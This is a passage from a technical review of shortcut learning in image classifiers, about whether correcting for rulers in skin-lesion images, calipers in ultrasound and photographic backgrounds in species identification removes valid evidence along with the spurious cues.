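Ignoring colour avoided the failure of ordinary training but gave up about 18 points of accuracy that were available in the new setting. The method recovered almost all of those points. Gains were smaller on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, adapting to the new style added 2.1 to 2.9 points. On Camelyon17, a collection of medical images, all the methods compared performed about equally well after careful tuning.

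The theory assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent within each class in a given place. In one synthetic test that broke this assumption, the method still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation was too weak to matter in the test data, or that a weaker condition is enough.

A stronger violation could do serious harm at a clinic. Suppose staff lay a ruler beside exactly the lesions that look suspicious. The ruler then adds no information, and the correct probability of malignancy for these lesions is still 33%. But 33% of them also receive the provisional label "malignant", and the correction formula turns this into 2.33. The algorithm caps values at 1, so it would give every one of these lesions a 100% probability of malignancy, although two-thirds are benign.

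## Evidence from medical images with rulers, ink and other artifacts

A ruler in an image can help or mislead a skin-cancer model, depending on when clinicians use rulers. A developer who plans to correct for rulers therefore needs to know how strongly they are correlated with malignancy. Writers usually trace the claim that networks learn this correlation to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page journal article. The public ISIC 2019 collection allows a more detailed check.

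### How often rulers accompany melanoma

The artifact masks of Wegley and colleagues cover 3,445 images with rulers, 9,187 with dark corners and 621 with ink. Wegley and colleagues do not break these counts down by diagnosis. Other researchers could do so by matching the masks to the diagnosis labels, but they would first have to separate rulers from hair, because the two share a mask file.

*GraphDerm* set aside all 5,704 ISIC 2019 images with a visible ruler and listed how many images of each diagnosis remained. Subtracting these counts from the full dataset's totals gives the number of images with a ruler for each diagnosis.

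| Diagnosis | Images | With a ruler | Share with a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 867 | 274 | 31.6% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 825 | 31.4% |
| Dermatofibroma (benign) | 239 | 74 | 31.0% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 1,335 | 29.5% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 177 | 28.2% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 785 | 23.6% |
| Melanocytic nevus (mole) | 12,875 | 2,193 | 17.0% |
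| Vascular lesion (benign) | 253 | 41 | 16.2% |
| All | 25,331 | 5,704 | 22.5% |

In ISIC 2019, melanomas are 1.7 times as likely as moles to appear with a ruler, but slightly less likely than benign keratoses. A ruler is therefore evidence for melanoma over a mole, but very weak evidence for a benign keratosis over melanoma. Clinicians may measure keratoses because some look like melanoma. The dataset also combines images from several centres, so differences in their habits and patients may explain part of the pattern.

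The two ruler counts differ widely, at 5,704 and 3,445, and neither paper explains why. The GraphDerm team screened images with a classifier and by eye, while Wegley and colleagues corrected the output of a network that outlines hair and rulers. If either method made more errors for some diagnoses than for others, the true shares would differ from those in the table.

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, measured the correlation between melanoma and seven artifacts in ISIC 2019, excluding the two carcinomas. The correlation for rulers was 0.14 in their training images and 0.16 in their test images. The counts in the table give about 0.09 for the same comparison. Coloured patches stuck to the skin had a correlation of about −0.14 with melanoma, and ink had almost none (0.02 to 0.03).

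These associations are weak. In the GraphDerm counts, 23.4% of images with a ruler show melanoma, compared with 16.2% of those without. Predicting melanoma from the ruler alone, instead of giving every image the same probability, would reduce the mean squared error only from 0.1467 to 0.1458. A ruler could improve predictions more in combination with other features. Still, if accuracy on ISIC 2019 fell by many points after a correction for rulers, the loss of this cue would probably not explain the whole drop.

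### The ruler's presence and the lesion's size

A network can react to a ruler far more strongly than such figures justify. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested a commercial network that its maker had trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars of six designs to photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

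Without a scale bar, the network recognised 87.0% of the melanomas and 87.9% of the moles. Four of the six bar designs cut the share of moles it recognised to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one design it called every mole malignant. Its sensitivity to melanoma did not change significantly. The lesions were the same throughout, so the bars could not reflect a clinician's suspicion. The effect varied greatly between designs, although every bar shows the same unit of length, which suggests that the network responded to how the bars looked, not the size they indicated.

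With two of the scale bars, AUROC fell significantly, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUROC of 0.520 is close to chance, so that bar disrupted the network's ranking of the lesions as well as raising its scores. Winkler and colleagues advised clinicians to leave scale bars out of images meant for such networks unless developers take specific measures against the effect. Leaving them out would prevent the false alarms but also remove the only reliable way to tell a lesion's size from a close-up.

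GraphDerm is the most direct attempt so far to use the lesion size that a ruler shows. It outlines the ruler and the lesion, estimates pixels per millimetre from the spacing of the ruler's marks, and calculates the lesion's area, perimeter and spread in physical units. It then links images of similar cases, so a network can classify each image from its own visual features and those of the images linked to it. Two cases count as similar if they agree on the three size measures, the patient's age and sex, the lesion's site on the body, and the source dataset.

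For 2,166 images spanning eight diagnoses, the average AUROC was 0.944 without links, 0.981 with them and 0.933 with random links. All of these images came from the set with rulers, so the presence of a ruler could not help the network tell diagnoses apart. This is useful because it removes the clinician's decision to measure from the comparison.

But GraphDerm did not test the size measures alone, so age, sex, body site or source dataset could account for the whole gain. The source dataset may itself be a shortcut, because clinics contribute different mixes of diagnoses. Size also affects only which images are linked, and using it more directly, such as by giving the network each lesion's diameter, might help more. Rebuilding the links without the three size measures could settle much of this.

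The scale estimates are also uncertain. On artificial rulers, the average error was 1.5 pixels per millimetre. In an image with a true scale of 25 pixels per millimetre, an error of that size would make a 6.0 mm lesion measure either 5.7 or 6.4 mm, which could change whether it meets a 6 mm criterion. The root mean squared error was much higher, at 6.6, so some estimates were far off. The team had no expert measurements of real rulers to check the estimates against.

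### Testing corrections on the same lesions

Most tests of corrections for these artifacts date from 2020 to 2023. Their designs differ in whether they can separate collateral loss from the loss of accuracy that depended on the shortcut.

In 2020, Bissoto and two colleagues tried and failed to make a network unlearn seven artifacts at once. On test images in which the artifacts pointed to the wrong diagnosis, its AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, objected that nobody had tested the artifacts one at a time, so failure on some could have spoiled the result for the rest.

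They therefore trained models to unlearn surgical ink and rulers separately. They compared two forms of adversarial removal, in which training makes a probe for the artifact fail, and a combination of the two. To create a strong shortcut, they removed the benign training images that contained the artifact and duplicated the malignant images that contained it, 20 times for ink and 18 times for rulers.

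The test images showed 130 lesions from Heidelberg, each photographed with and without ink. The ruler test used the ink-free photographs with rulers pasted onto them. The table gives AUROC.

| Training | Ink model, plain images | Ink model, inked images | Ruler model, plain images | Ruler model, images with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
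| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

This design can detect collateral loss as a lower AUROC on the plain images, where the largest fall was only 0.007. However, the ordinary networks ranked these lesions almost perfectly, so a corrected network could lose several valid signs of melanoma and still rank such easy cases correctly using the remaining signs.

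Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also unlearned rulers in a network trained on the original, unskewed data, and tested it on harder images. AUROC was almost unchanged on dermatoscope images from a teaching atlas (0.818, against 0.819 for the same type of network without unlearning). It was slightly lower on two sets of ordinary photographs (0.610 against 0.616, and 0.760 against 0.768). It was higher on two other sets of 100 images each (0.886 against 0.853, and 0.882 against 0.744), but each set had only 20 malignant lesions, so these gains are imprecise.

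The harder tests show no evidence of serious damage, but they cannot distinguish the two kinds of loss because the researchers did not divide the results by whether an image contained a ruler. An improvement from ignoring misleading rulers could therefore have hidden a loss of valid signs.

### Editing the picture

Other corrections remove the artifact from the image before the network processes it. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them, half of which showed melanoma. They then filled in the corners using two methods that extend the surrounding colours, and tested the same network again.

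The table covers the 846 test images with the largest dark corners. For the last row, the researchers instead left the test images unchanged and trained a new network on images with realistic artificial corners.

| Treatment | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Corners filled in, Navier–Stokes method | 81% | 43% | 0.67 |
| Corners filled in, Telea method | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |
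| Network trained with artificial corners | 39% | 80% | 0.63 |

Before Telea filling, the network called almost every image melanoma, so it missed only 1% of melanomas. After filling, it missed 28%, but the higher AUROC indicates that filling made it better at telling the lesions apart. Training with artificial corners raised accuracy on these images from 51% to 60%, but the new network missed 61% of melanomas, so a clinic that used it would need to choose a different threshold.

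The original network had never seen dark corners in training, so it could not have learned from that data to use them as a shortcut for predicting melanoma. A fall in AUROC after filling would therefore point to damage to the image rather than a lost shortcut. The only falls were of 0.01, in images where the corners were small or barely visible. The study had no second photograph of each lesion without the corners, so it cannot show how much of the lesion the filling covered or how well the network would have done on a corner-free image.

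Bissoto and colleagues removed far more with NoiseCrop, which replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured dots and then enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. They deliberately discarded lesion size, arguing that it is unreliable when clinics follow no common standard for scale. For training, they also divided the images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artifacts, and minimised the error in the group with the highest error.

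To test this, they selected images so that, for five of the seven artifacts, the link to melanoma was stronger than usual in the training set and reversed in the test set. The correlation for rulers was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.58, group training raised it to 0.68, and adding NoiseCrop raised it to 0.74. NoiseCrop alone raised the ordinary network's AUROC above 0.72 without retraining. The network had evidently learned valid signs of melanoma, but the artifacts had outweighed them in its predictions.

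Group training did worse than ordinary training when the artifacts had their natural correlations. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that such losses can be illusory, because a network that uses shortcuts scores well on images from its own source. That is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. Using the shortcut raises a network's score on images from the same source and lowers it on images with reversed correlations. Neither score shows how well a network could do without the shortcut, and the study had no reference model for measuring that.

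Results on four outside collections give more reason to suspect collateral loss. Group training with NoiseCrop consistently beat ordinary training on one collection and did worse on the other three. Bissoto and colleagues think that hiding the background also deprived the network of weaker shortcuts. But losing information about the lesion's size, or valid evidence in the surrounding skin, would also worsen the results. Replacing the background without enlarging the lesion would help show whether losing the lesion's apparent size in the frame contributed.

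A model that ignores everything outside the lesion can lose predictive information. Bissoto and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks did considerably better than chance even when the lesion was completely hidden. Some of that performance surely comes from rulers, patches and similar artifacts, but some could come from the condition of the surrounding skin, which a clinician may also consider.

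### Results from 2025 and 2026

The background replacement of Attia and Mukherjee (2026) resembles NoiseCrop, but it uses realistic skin and keeps the lesion at its original size. On 342 test images, half of them melanoma, the corrected network classified 83.6% correctly and the original 84.8%. The two networks' AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.913 and 0.912, so the difference in accuracy may come from the threshold.

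The difference is four images, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.62, which implies that exactly one of the two networks was right on about 36 images. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 2.3. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the original network may owe part of its score to the background. Without a reference model, it is unclear whether the network lost a small amount of valid signal even though its total score was stable.

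The method is most likely to erase parts of large lesions. To keep rulers out of its lesion outlines, it excludes the outer margin of the image and a zone in the upper right corner, where rulers often lie in this collection. If a lesion extends into those areas, the method can treat part of it as background and paint skin over it. An audit of this correction should assess large and small lesions separately, especially since large size is itself a warning sign.

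Pahde and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of collateral loss in medical images, using planted artifacts. Accuracy on clean images was 5 to 14 points lower when they corrected every image than when they used a detector to choose which images to correct. However, a planted artifact gives no information about a lesion's size or a clinician's suspicion, so these results do not show how much valid evidence a correction for real rulers would destroy.

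### Calipers on ovarian ultrasound

Sometimes an artifact that looks like a shortcut does not predict the label. Ultrasound examiners often mark the edges of a tumour with calipers, small electronic crosses used to measure distance. Calipers could become a shortcut, as rulers can. In *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, Christiansen, Epstein and colleagues (2021) trained a group of three networks to tell benign from malignant ovarian tumours, then checked for this. Calipers appeared in about 80% of the images of each kind.

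The networks recognised 88.8% of malignant cases and 79.1% of benign ones in images with calipers, compared with 89.6% and 82.4% in images without them. Their outputs did not differ significantly between the two sets of images. Calipers were equally common in malignant and benign cases. This may be because expert examiners assessed all the women under a structured protocol before the outcome was known, although the paper does not examine the cause.

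The comparison used different images with and without calipers, so it is less exact than adding calipers to the same images, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars. Finding no difference also does not prove that there is none. But if calipers are equally common beside benign and malignant tumours, their presence alone cannot make a network more accurate. Correcting for calipers would bring little benefit here and could still damage the features that show the tumour's edge, where the caliper crosses lie.

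Christiansen and colleagues also compared two types of ultrasound image. The networks recognised more malignant tumours in power Doppler images, which show blood flow, than in greyscale ones (88.2% against 82.9%), with similar results for benign tumours. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra information about blood flow. A developer who knew only that performance varied with image type might have mistaken this legitimate signal for an equipment artifact.

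### Should a model use the clinician's suspicion?

Even a developer with perfect measurements would have to decide whether a model should treat the presence of a ruler as evidence. One position is that it should, because the ruler reflects a clinician's suspicion, which is valid evidence. A dermatologist may measure a lesion because the patient says it has grown or because it feels firm, and a single photograph shows neither. A model that ignores the ruler loses this information and will make more mistakes at a clinic where rulers are used this way.

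The opposing position is based on how people use a second opinion. In the invented clinic from earlier sections, 20% of all lesions and 33% of measured ones are malignant, and a certain appearance doubles the odds of malignancy. A dermatologist who measures a lesion because of the patient's history starts from odds of 1 to 2. If the lesion has that appearance, a model that ignores the ruler gives a probability of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2, which is double the clinic's overall odds of 1 to 4. The dermatologist then doubles the starting odds and correctly arrives at 50%.

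A model that uses the ruler reports 50%, or four times the overall odds. That figure is correct by itself, but it already includes the dermatologist's suspicion. If the dermatologist treats it as independent advice and multiplies the starting odds by four, the result is 67%, which is more confident without any added evidence. Conversely, when a dermatologist wrongly dismisses a lesion and does not measure it, the missing ruler lowers the model's score just when a second opinion would be most useful.

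The other objection is that clinics differ in when they use rulers. *Computer-aided clinical image analysis for non-invasive assessment of tumor thickness* describes a German university hospital where a nurse photographed every melanoma in the study with a ruler for scale. If a clinic does this for all its patients, a ruler is no sign that a clinician found the lesion suspicious. If another clinic follows the advice of Winkler and colleagues and stops using scale bars, a missing ruler no longer suggests that a lesion is benign. Even within ISIC 2019, the presence of a ruler does not separate melanoma from benign keratosis.

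The case against using the ruler's presence is stronger for most purposes, because a ruler is a poor record of what the clinician thought. A clinic that wants a model to use the dermatologist's suspicion could ask the dermatologist to enter a rating before seeing the model's answer. Developers could then check how well the rating predicts the diagnosis at each clinic, and leave it out when the model serves as a second opinion. This takes extra work, and old photographs have no such ratings. For a tool that ranks urgent referrals within one clinic, the ruler may be an acceptable substitute if someone regularly checks that it still predicts malignancy there.

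The choice changes how much of a drop in accuracy counts as damage. In the earlier audit example, a correction lowered accuracy on malignant lesions with rulers from 90% to 80%, and the reference model, which could not use the shortcut, reached 85%. If suspicion is legitimate evidence, that reference model is the wrong standard, and all 10 points count as damage. If the model must give an independent opinion, 5 of the points are accuracy it should never have gained from the shortcut, and only the other 5 are collateral loss.

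Size belongs on the list of valid concepts under either position. A developer can test whether a network uses the ruler to judge size by editing the spacing of the ruler's marks and nothing else. Halving the spacing doubles the lesion's apparent diameter, so the score should change if the network uses the scale, but not if it only detects the ruler. If the network responds to this edit before the correction but not afterwards, the correction has removed its ability to judge size. If it never responded, it lacked that ability before the correction. The results of Winkler and colleagues suggest this may be common.

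## Evidence from photographs: backgrounds and habitat

Many species live in particular habitats, so the background of a photograph is evidence about the animal in it. Open water behind a distant bird makes a gull more likely and a woodpecker less likely. But the background also shows things specific to one place, such as a fence or a bend in a track. If a model associates these with a species, they won't help it at a new site and may mislead it. A correction that removes the background removes both kinds of information. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model will be used on photographs from new sites.

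### Swapping backgrounds in everyday photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs of either the same class or a random class. They also made images of the object alone on black and of the background alone. They trained a ResNet-50 network on each version and tested it on the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 11.1.

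| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Object only | Background only | Same-class background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 63.2 | 40.5 | 73.8 | 53.6 |
| Background only | 49.1 | 19.2 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 17.1 |
| Same-class background | 75.0 | 61.7 | 41.6 | 74.4 | 51.4 |
| Random background | 73.2 | 74.9 | 14.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

A network trained only on backgrounds classified almost half of the ordinary photographs correctly. Training with random backgrounds, which carry no information about the class, lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on ordinary photographs and raised it by 18.0 points on images with random backgrounds.

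Most of that loss probably came from the cutting and pasting. The network trained on same-class backgrounds could still use the background, yet it scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs. A fairer comparison is between the two networks trained on pasted images. The one trained on random backgrounds scored 1.8 points lower on ordinary photographs and 3.1 lower on same-class backgrounds, but 20.2 higher on random ones. Given the last two differences, it would be more accurate overall if more than about 13% of images had random backgrounds and the rest had same-class ones. However, a same-class swap can put a duck in a desert, because both backgrounds come from the class "bird". The comparison therefore leaves out any finer link between species and habitat.

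Xiao and colleagues estimated that the ordinary network needed the background for about 35% of images. It classified these images correctly when shown the full photograph, but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must have caused some of these failures, since accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from an image of the same class.

More data helped more than randomizing the backgrounds. A network trained on about four times as many ordinary photographs reached 96.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.6% on images with random backgrounds, beating the network trained on random backgrounds in both cases. The network with more data still relied on context, since its accuracy was 14.3 points higher with same-class backgrounds than with random ones.

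Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 newer models on objects pasted onto increasingly unrelated scenes. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights that ten existing classifiers use to recognise them. Accuracy fell steadily from the most to the least related scenes, by 9 to 19 points. Nature scenes caused most of the interference, while some scenes with human surroundings had the opposite effect. Given only the background, six representative models picked the right class from about 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most closely related to the right one.

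One model got some answers wrong even though many patches of the image still pointed to the right object. Using those patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same images they had used to develop the method. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the harm from a misleading background without deleting it.

Models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects against plain backgrounds than on the original photographs. Bersch and colleagues did not retrain the models for this test, so the drop may be partly due to the unfamiliar kind of image.

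### Masking the background in bird photographs

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) show how large that reaction can be. They used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, blacked out the background, and trained classifiers on the result. For unusual backgrounds, they used the Waterbirds images, which show the same birds pasted onto other scenes. The table compares networks trained and tested only on unmasked images with networks trained and tested only on masked ones.

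| Network | Layers trained | Ordinary photographs, unmasked | Ordinary photographs, masked | Pasted scenes, unmasked | Pasted scenes, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Last only | 88.0% | 85.7% | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | All | 89.6% | 90.3% | 76.2% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | Last only | 89.2% | 90.1% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B | All | 89.4% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.8% |

Masking raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on the pasted scenes and lowered it on ordinary photographs in only one of the four cases. Lost habitat information is an unlikely cause of that drop. When the researchers masked only the test images, that network's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 77.5%. Retraining the last layer on masked images brought it back to 85.7%, and retraining every layer brought it to 90.3%. Most of the initial fall was therefore a reaction to the black areas.

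Hiding the background at a late stage of the network worked less well. The fully trained ConvNeXt-B scored 88.8% on ordinary photographs and 78.4% on pasted scenes. By that stage, the activations at the bird's position may already contain information from its surroundings.

Habitat may still help identify birds, despite these results. The training set had only about 30 photographs per species, which is too few to learn much about where each species lives. People also tend to take well-lit, focused pictures with the subject in the centre, so the plumage is usually visible. Photographs of museum specimens may contain no habitat information to lose. *Optimizing Image Capture for Computer Vision-Powered Taxonomic Identification and Trait Recognition* (2025) recommends standard backgrounds for specimens. In its example, removing the background made a species classifier's heatmap concentrate on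 the specimen, although a heatmap cannot show whether the identification improved.

### Camera traps at new sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect movement or heat. They provide a natural test because the background hardly changes within a site but differs completely between sites. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photos from 10 sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on photos from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites in the same region, with mostly the same species. They used either the whole image or a crop around the animal.

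Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, repeated the comparison on validation images from the same collection and also masked the background left inside the crop. The table gives accuracy, which for the later study is averaged over three networks.

| Study | Input | Same sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues | Whole image | 80.9% | 59.0% |
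| Beery and colleagues | Crop | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Whole image | 84.6% | 55.9% |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Crop | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| Vyskočil and Picek | Crop with background masked | 87.3% | 73.5% |

Cropping raised accuracy even at familiar sites, partly because a crop enlarges the animal and gives the network more detail. That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing the background. In the 2018 study, cropping raised accuracy by 10.9 points at familiar sites and 21.5 points at new ones. The 10.6-point difference is a rough estimate of how much accuracy improved because the network no longer relied on familiar scenery.

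Masking the rest of the background lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at the same sites and 2.2 points at new ones. If the remaining background had acted mainly as a shortcut, masking it should have helped at new sites. Vyskočil and Picek found that the segmentation began to fail on small animals and infrared pictures, so masking may have removed parts of the animal. The surroundings may also have held useful information, such as clues to the animal's size. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

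Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, kept the original training pictures and added artificial ones, made by pasting cut-out animals photographed in the Serengeti onto empty scenes. This raised a detector's average precision at held-out sites by 8% (plus or minus 2%) compared with training on the original pictures alone. The empty scenes came from those held-out sites, so the result applies to sites that already have pictures without animals and may not hold for completely new ones.

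The detector became substantially worse on eight classes, 17% of the total, including the hippopotamus and the waterbuck. Both usually stay near water, so pasting them onto random scenes may have removed useful habitat information. But the detector also did worse on elephants and rodents, and it generally did better on species with more usable cut-outs. Pasting hippopotamuses only onto waterside scenes would help to show whether the loss of habitat information caused the decline.

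Backgrounds also change over time at a single site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for identifying species, at 546 camera traps. Without training on local pictures, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 traps but reached only 50–80% at another 162. At 20 selected traps, further training on each site's past pictures lowered average accuracy on later ones from 75.8% to 53.2%. A gentler form of training that also compensated for rare species raised it to 82.2%. They blame the scarcity of some species and changes over time in both animals and scenery, but they did not measure the effect of scenery alone.

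They preserved context by enlarging each crop by 50% to keep some background and, in the main tests, by giving the model a list of the species expected at the site. The list provides information about habitat, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the scenery.

### Adding location deliberately

Other researchers supply the location itself. In *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look similar but tend to live in different places. They trained one model to identify species from images and another to predict which species occur at a given place and time of year. They then multiplied the two predictions:

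P(*y* | *I*, *x*) ∝ P(*y* | *I*) P(*y* | *x*)

Here *y* is the species, *I* the image, and *x* the location and date. The formula assumes that all species are equally common overall, and that image and location are independent once the species is known.

| Collection | Image only | With location and date |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018, 8,142 species | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| iNaturalist 2017, 5,089 species | 63.3% | 69.6% |
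| BirdSnap, 500 bird species | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| YFCC, 100 everyday categories (location only) | 50.2% | 50.7% |

The iNaturalist figures come from validation images. On the private test set for 2018, the gain was 8.3 points instead of 12.5. Location still helped a stronger image classifier, raising accuracy on the validation images from 66.2% to 77.5%. The gain on BirdSnap was small partly because 40% of the images had no location. Everyday categories such as "iPod" gained almost nothing because they occur nearly everywhere.

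Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption fails if the image classifier already uses the background. Suppose plumage favours species B over species A by 2 to 1, while a coastal location favours A by 4 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1 for A, a probability of 67%. If the classifier has also used the sea in the background, and the sea is evidence only that the bird is on the coast, the formula counts the coast twice and the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. Masking the background before adding location could prevent this, but Mac Aodha and colleagues did not test that combination.

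Later work has also found that location information improves image classification. *RANGE* (2025) began with an image classifier that had 66.1% accuracy on iNaturalist 2018, and every location model it tested improved that accuracy. *iNatAg* (2025) found that latitude and longitude consistently helped identify crops and weeds.

In the PlantCLEF competition, entrants have to list all the plants in a photograph of a small plot. *Tile-Based ViT Inference with Visual-Cluster Priors for Zero-Shot Multi-Species Plant Identification* (2025) grouped the test photographs by appearance and favoured species that the model often predicted within each group. The groups partly matched geographic and ecological differences, so this method used the look of the vegetation as evidence. The same team's next paper, *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (Erten, Gustineli and Cheung,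 2026), marked down species that did not fit the location and altitude. This step was one of the two that improved the team's score most, while isolating individual plants with a segmentation model brought no improvement.

Coordinates are more practical than scenery because they mean the same thing at a new site, and a developer can leave them out without retraining the image classifier. But the location model of Mac Aodha and colleagues learned from places where volunteers had reported each species. It treated a lack of reports as evidence of absence, so it will lower the score of a species that is spreading into a new area. The reports were also concentrated in North America, Europe and New Zealand. The test images probably had the same bias, so the benefit of using coordinates may be smaller elsewhere.

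### The Waterbirds benchmark

The Waterbirds dataset, which many researchers use to test corrections, cannot measure the loss of real habitat information. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the dataset's creators cut birds out of CUB photographs and pasted them onto water scenes (oceans and lakes) or land scenes (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching scene, but in the test set only half do.

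Because of this even split, the scene does not help predict the type of bird in the test set. Suppose the two types are equally common in the wild and 95% of each stay in their own habitat. A model that used only the scene would be right 95% of the time in the wild but 50% of the time on the benchmark. Its accuracy in the worst subgroup, the main score usually reported, would be zero.

The Waterbirds benchmark treats the scene as an arbitrary label. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) introduced a copy called Citybirds, with urban and rural scenes instead of water and land, on the premise that the two benchmarks should be equally valid. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out that Waterbirds' creators assumed the background was irrelevant to the task. Researchers still make this assumption. In *Automated Background Swapping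 for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the prompt for a vision-language model includes an instruction to ignore the background.

The case for such tests is that they isolate reliance on the background. Real photographs with unusual backgrounds may also differ in lighting, distance or pose. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a natural alternative, CounterAnimal, with photographs of 45 kinds of animals in typical and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. The image model CLIP did significantly worse on the unusual ones, but some of those may have been harder for other reasons. In Waterbirds, the scene does not depend on the bird's pose or the quality of the picture, so a gap in accuracy between matching and non-matching scenes is much easier to interpret. The benchmark can also reveal damage to the bird's own features. For example, LEACE lowered accuracy on matching scenes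 far below that of the reference model.

A clean measurement may still be a poor guide to how well a correction works on natural photographs. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) compared methods that use context labels in training. The difference between methods was about ten times as large on Waterbirds as on either of the paper's own benchmarks of natural images. The paper concludes that partly artificial datasets such as Waterbirds may make these methods look better than they are.

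Reweighting the subgroups can partly correct for the missing value of habitat. Joint subspace estimation, the method by Holstege and colleagues that came close to the reference model, lowered average accuracy on matching scenes from 95.2% to 90.4% and raised it on non-matching scenes from 75.2% to 89.6%. With an even split between the two kinds of scene, overall accuracy rises by 4.8 points. If 95% of birds were in their usual habitat, it would fall by almost 4 points, and at about 75% it would stay the same. This calculation assumes that real habitats would help the network as much as the pasted scenes did.

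### When the background is worth keeping

The background is most useful in the region where the model learned it. *Is conservation AI ready?* notes that vegetation and the local mix of species can change independently of the animal's identity. The relationship between background and species can change even at a fixed camera. Beery and colleagues split their pictures into training and test sets by alternate days, because a single cut-off date made the task harder as vegetation and species changed with the seasons. None of the camera-trap comparisons found the whole background worth keeping, even at familiar sites, although the crops had the advantage of extra detail. Location and lists of local species transfer better, but they require records from the region.

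A model has a better chance of learning a species' real habitat if the species is common. If all the pictures of a species come from one site, the model cannot tell features of the habitat from peculiarities of the site. At the traps that Jeon and colleagues studied, the two rarest species had about 49 pictures on average, compared with about 4,500 for the two most common. In Norman's (2022) study of tropical forests with different levels of disturbance, *Can CNN‐based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, leaving out the rarest species raised accuracy from 72.8% to 76.3%, and adding training images raised it to 82.8%. This is only indirect evidence about backgrounds, since rare species are harder to learn for other reasons too.

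Context should also help when the animal is small or blurred. Xiao and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The most direct evidence comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who altered Waterbirds images so that the background would be useful when the bird was hard to see. For real pictures, Beery and colleagues list small, blurred and camouflaged animals among the main difficulties, and *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) also describes small animals as hard to classify. Segmentation is least reliable on such animals, so masking may remove part of the animal along with the context that could have helped identify it. A loose crop avoids some of that damage, and adding the location can restore some of the habitat information.
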